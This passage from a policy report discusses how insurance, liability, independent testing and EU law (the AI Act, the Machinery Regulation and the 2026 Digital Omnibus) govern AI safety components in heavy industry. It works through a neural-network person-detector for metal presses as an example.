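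The controller is a good investment in the first case and a bad one in the second. But an insurer would need about 3,000 years of accident-free operation to rule out the second case from experience alone. It would therefore have to set the premium by judging the plant's safety case and its other layers of protection, and could reward good evidence only to the extent that it could recognise it.

Insurers can learn faster from frequent, smaller losses. Tomei and colleagues cite the precedent of cyber insurance, where insurers charge companies with weak security more or refuse to cover them. They also list obstacles, including AI systems that nobody can inspect, unsettled law, and many companies' dependence on the same few models. Insurance works best when few customers make claims at once, but one mistake in a shared model could affect hundreds of plants simultaneously. Investors could take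 on some of this risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a specified disaster happens, but somebody would still have to estimate the disaster's probability.

Liability law puts the cost on whoever caused the harm. It needs no measurement beforehand, but a court has to decide afterwards whether the fault lay with the model's developer, the company that installed it or the plant's own staff. Liability is a weaker incentive when a company cannot pay for the damage. A developer worth $50 million that causes a $1 billion accident can pay for at most 5% of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance partly solves this, and American law already requires nuclear power stations to carry it.

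The incentives could reinforce each other. Arbel expects that safety practices companies adopt voluntarily could become the standard of reasonable care that courts apply in negligence cases. A company would then risk paying damages for ignoring these practices, even if no regulator required them.

### Who would do the measuring

Most of these rewards require someone to establish how safe an AI system is, and companies have little reason to pay for tests that also help their competitors. The National Academies committee proposes a publicly funded, independent body that would test systems and publish the results, like crash-test ratings for cars. Companies would have to report accidents and near misses caused by an AI misreading its surroundings. Experts would keep updating the test scenarios to include recent failures and to stop developers from designing systems just to pass the tests.

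Physical test sites can't reproduce every combination of conditions, so the committee also wants detailed computer simulations, which the test sites would be used to check for accuracy. For heavy industry, this would mean simulating common equipment and collecting records of how it fails. The committee thinks manufacturers should show that a system is safe before it is widely used, instead of leaving investigators to find out after accidents.

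The first part of Carchidi's money would be better spent on such a body than on a programme limited to one technique. A neuro-symbolic system that was more reliable would do well in the body's tests. Tax authorities, government buyers and insurers could also use the results to decide what to reward, which would be better than relying on a company's own description of its research.

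## European law on AI in machinery and infrastructure

The American proposals would mostly reward companies for better evidence, whereas the European Union makes evidence a condition of sale. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" AI. Its Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside assessment of some safety functions that use machine learning. In July 2026, before either law had taken effect for AI in machinery, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties and changed how the two laws interact.

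### When AI counts as high-risk

Under the AI Act, AI in a product such as a lift or a pressure vessel is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law on that kind of product requires an outside assessment. AI in infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list, so a controller like the one at Yokkaichi would be high-risk only if it counted as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

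Much depends on the term "safety component", which the Omnibus defines as a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The developer decides what the purpose is. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or ordinary quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A company therefore can't escape the rules by calling automatic braking "user assistance", because people would be in danger if the braking failed. A harder case is a controller that only saves energy and is backed up by a shutdown system. If the controller fails, the shutdown system will usually prevent an accident, but the definition sets no probability of an accident below which the controller no longer counts as a safety component.

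The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, document the design and make the system log events. People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for errors and stop the system. After the sale, the developer must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical target for reliability. The developer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen beforehand. One company could choose a threshold of one error in 100 and another company one in a million, and each would have to justify its choice. This flexibility is understandable in a law that covers both gas valves and exam marking, but a numerical target then has to come from elsewhere, usually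 a technical standard.

The rules differ by sector:

| Where the AI safety component is | Main law | High-risk AI duties apply from | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic | AI Act | 2 December 2027 | The developer |
| Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres | AI Act together with the product's own law | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the product's own law requires |
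| Machinery | Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest | An outside body, unless standards cover everything and the law allows self-assessment |
| Trains, aircraft, cars | The sector's own law, which has to take the AI Act's requirements into account | No common date | The sector's own authorities or assessors |

Oddly, infrastructure gets the lightest check under the AI Act. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists outside products, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor. A developer may assess its own AI for cutting off a city's gas supply in an emergency, while an AI camera that protects one worker at a press will probably need an independent assessment. Energy regulators and network operators may ask for more, but the Act does not require them to.

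The AI Act also exempts older designs. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Leaving a design unchanged keeps its operating record valid, but the exemption also gives the company a reason not to correct a flaw if the correction would count as a significant change.

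### How the two laws now fit together

The AI Act originally applied directly to AI safety components in machinery. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and lawmakers agreed on it in May 2026. It moved machinery to the group of products, including trains and aircraft, that follow their own sector's law. KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change for machinery came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

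The AI Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but its duties no longer apply directly to that AI. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which can change details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The requirements must cover risk management, accuracy, logs, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting, and apply by 2 August 2028.

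To be sure of meeting that deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the delegated act by about the start of April 2028, because the European Parliament and the national governments have two months to object and can extend this by another two. If the delegated act is late, AI in lifts will have to meet the AI Act's duties in August 2028 but AI in presses will not, because the Omnibus has already removed machinery from the AI Act's direct rules.

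The Machinery Regulation has its own rules on AI. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that always need an outside assessment. Most are traditionally hazardous products, such as vehicle lifts in garages. Two concern AI that carries out a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One of these covers safety components, and the other covers systems built into machines.

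The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), does not cover all of heavy industry. It excludes trains, ships and aircraft, though not machinery mounted on them. It also excludes machinery for nuclear sites if complying with the regulation might undermine nuclear safety.

### A person-detector for a press

Suppose a company wants to sell a camera system for metal-forming presses. A neural network monitors the danger zone and stops the press when it detects a person or a hand. Factories usually use a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the press when anything interrupts them. But a large metal sheet also interrupts the beams, and the company hopes its network can distinguish the sheet from the worker holding it.

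The developer first needs a target failure rate, which neither law sets, so engineers derive it from a risk analysis and the machinery standards. Suppose the result is SIL 2, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, and a worker reaches into the press 60 times an hour. If any missed hand could be dangerous, the network may miss at most one in 60 million. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to record 180 million hands without a miss, which would take three million hours on one press.

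This could be feasible for a press. The company could fit its camera to 1,000 presses that keep their light curtains, and run the network in shadow mode, like the detection system on the Stuttgart train. If each press ran for 4,000 hours a year, the trial would take nine months. The light curtains would protect the workers and log every interruption, so staff could find the network's misses. Finding missed obstacles on a railway is much harder. The result would support a claim only about that version of the network in factories with similar lighting, gloves and work.

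The Omnibus lets national governments permit real-world trials of high-risk AI in machinery before the product goes on sale, once they have set detailed rules for the trials. The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, where developers work under a regulator's supervision, will be open to machinery only to the extent that the Machinery Regulation incorporates the AI Act's requirements.

The company must then work out which category its product belongs to, and lawyers may disagree about this. "Self-evolving" could cover only networks that keep learning in the factory, or any network whose behaviour came from training. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, manufacturers' associations complained that the term's meaning was unsettled. The Commission's guide to the regulation is meant to help, but it was unfinished in April 2026 and will not be binding.

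For now, whether the detector's behaviour counts as self-evolving makes little difference to who assesses it. If it does, an outside assessment is compulsory. Otherwise, the detector is still a protective device that detects people, which belongs to a second list of risky products. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) state that manufacturers can assess products on this second list themselves only if harmonised standards, the ones the EU officially recognises, cover all the requirements and the manufacturers follow them fully. No such standard yet covers AI in a safety function, so the company needs an outside assessor either way. Once one exists, whether the company can assess its own detector will depend on the meaning of "self-evolving".

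The outside assessor, called a notified body, is usually a private testing company that a national government has authorised. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists the available procedures. In a type-examination, the notified body examines the design and a sample, and the manufacturer then makes identical copies. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing its products. Unit verification covers a single machine and would suit a press built to order.

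The notified body would check the detector against the regulation's safety requirements. For self-evolving control systems, these include keeping the machine within its defined task and space, recording data about safety decisions, and allowing the machine to be corrected at any time. The press has to stop within a fraction of a second, so a person cannot approve each decision. Human oversight could instead mean that a supervisor reviews the logs and can switch the press back to a light curtain.

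If the detector passes, the company signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and can sell it in every EU country. National governments may not block it on grounds that the regulation covers. But if the company retrains the network, the old certificate may not cover the new version. The rules also depend on when the detector goes on sale:

| Date of sale | Rules for the press detector |
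|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive of 2006, which has no category for AI |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The Machinery Regulation with added requirements equivalent to the AI Act's |

A company that holds a certificate under the old directive can keep using it until it expires. If the new AI requirements apply to its product, the company needs only a supplementary certificate covering them.

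### Why the standards are late

A good standard turns a general duty, such as stopping a press in time, into something an assessor can check. ISO 13855, which covers the placement of protective devices, tells engineers to assume that a hand approaches at up to 2 metres per second. If the camera, neural network and brake together take 0.2 seconds to stop the press, the system must begin responding when the hand is at least 40 centimetres away, plus an allowance for how finely the device can detect. Assessors have no comparable rule for how many hands a neural network must be tested on, or in what variety of gloves and lighting.

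The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for companies that supply AI, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The published standard can help an assessor judge how a company organises its work, but it does not specify how accurate a detector must be.

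The machinery standards have a similar gap. By April 2026 experts had reviewed around 670 existing standards to see whether they met the new regulation. The European Commission plans to recognise them with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A press manufacturer can therefore keep using an existing standard for the frame and the brakes, but that standard will not be enough for the press's AI.

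Some of the delay comes from procedure. The Commission's consultants check draft standards before it recognises them, and industry representatives at the April meeting complained that disagreements with these consultants slowed the work. To save time, the representatives suggested adopting whichever side's version was stricter. The difficulty of the subject is probably a bigger cause. Researchers do not agree on how to measure robustness, so it is hard to write a test for it. The aviation committee has also missed its target for guidance on machine learning, and the ISO/IEC specification on AI and functional safety is unfinished. These groups follow different procedures, so European bureaucracy cannot be the whole explanation.

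Even conventional machine safety is unsettled in places. At the same meeting, France reported that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing machine risks, appeared to conflict with the regulation. The regulation requires physical barriers for certain hazards, while the draft would allow other solutions where guards are impractical. The outcome could affect where even a highly reliable detector may replace a guard.

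The missing standards are a main reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties, by 16 months for infrastructure and by a year for products. American railways also got extra time to install automatic braking, but they knew which accidents they had to prevent, while European manufacturers are still waiting for standards that define "appropriate" accuracy.

Approval is still possible despite the delay. The trade union confederation ETUC points out that a notified body can become accredited to assess AI in machines without harmonised standards. The accreditor checks whether the body's procedures reflect the state of the art and its staff are competent, and the body demonstrates its methods on test models. However, two notified bodies might demand different evidence for the same detector, and a manufacturer could choose the more lenient body.

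### Duplication and the gap before 2028

Manufacturers' main complaint was that they would have to satisfy two laws with overlapping requirements. Four European associations, representing makers of construction, garden and material-handling equipment and machine tools, asked the Commission to delay the Machinery Regulation's AI provisions until at least 24 months after the official guide was complete. They feared that authorities would interpret the rules differently. By March 2026 they had dropped this request without giving a reason, and asked only for a delay to the cybersecurity rules. Their estimates of more than €1 million per product platform, and up to €5 million in extra costs for some manufacturers, cover cybersecurity but not the AI rules.

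*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says the Omnibus spares manufacturers separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine. The benefit may be smaller than this suggests, because the AI Act already made its requirements part of the product's normal assessment and let companies cover AI in their existing risk and quality management systems. Without the Omnibus, manufacturers would still have faced two sets of definitions, guides and standards, so the complaint about duplication had some basis.

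The unions object that the Omnibus replaced known protections with unknown ones. Writing for ETUC in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but that a standard cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee.

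The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent yet to the AI Act's rules on training data. But moving machinery from the AI Act to that regulation takes less from workers before August 2028 than has been claimed, because the AI Act's duties for products will not apply until then anyway. The gap before that date comes from the postponement of those duties. The Machinery Regulation also requires records of safety decisions in self-evolving systems, although a forklift whose network no longer learns might fall outside that rule. The larger risk is that the delegated act will be late or weak.

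Other critics think the Omnibus did too little for industry. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a post on a constitutional law blog, that the EU overregulates high-risk AI and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The new dates do only buy time. The eventual requirements for machinery are also supposed to protect people as well as the AI Act's would have, so a company that found the Act's requirements too demanding has gained little beyond a delay and a single rulebook.

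### Whether the rules deter AI or open a market

A common European rule could also help companies sell AI. IEC 61508 discourages AI in safety functions, but the Machinery Regulation gives companies a legal way to put a learned safety function on the market, with one certificate valid throughout the EU. The outside assessment need not be permanent. The reasons for keeping a risky product in the strictest category include a lack of standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk. If standards appear and methods improve, the Commission can move learned safety components to the list that allows self-assessment, which gives manufacturers a reason to help write the standards.

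There is little evidence for either effect. In August 2026 a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly asked which local companies made machinery that would count as high-risk AI. The British regulator, the Office for Product Safety & Standards, replied in *Follow Up Response from DSC Meeting* (2026) that a consultation in Belfast had identified none, and that people there thought such products were rare even globally. Someone had heard of quarry excavators, probably under development in Asia, that learn the landscape and adapt as it changes.

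One consultation in a small region cannot show whether European rules deter companies from making such products. The products would be rare if the rules had that effect, but also if companies could not yet make them safe enough to sell. The excavator example suggests that people had in mind machines that keep learning while they work. Adelard's objection to AI that learns in service applies to these machines, so it is not surprising that they are rare. Detectors that stop learning before sale may be much more common.

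Approvals cannot settle the question yet, because the Machinery Regulation does not apply until January 2027. After that, governments could count how many learned safety functions the notified bodies approve or reject, at which safety integrity level (SIL), and how long each assessment takes. Many applications but few approvals would suggest that the evidence is hard to produce. Few applications would better fit the claim that the rules deter companies, especially if the same companies were selling similar products outside Europe.

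Accident records could show whether the rules make machines safer. Every five years, governments must send the Commission data on accidents involving risky machinery, but a contractor analysing the data told the April meeting that national figures were inconsistent and lacked detail. Industry representatives and governments wanted to know whether the machine itself had caused each accident. For a learned detector, investigators would also need the software version, the logged images and the number of hours that similar machines had run without a miss. The Commission could use the delegated act to require manufacturers to keep these records.
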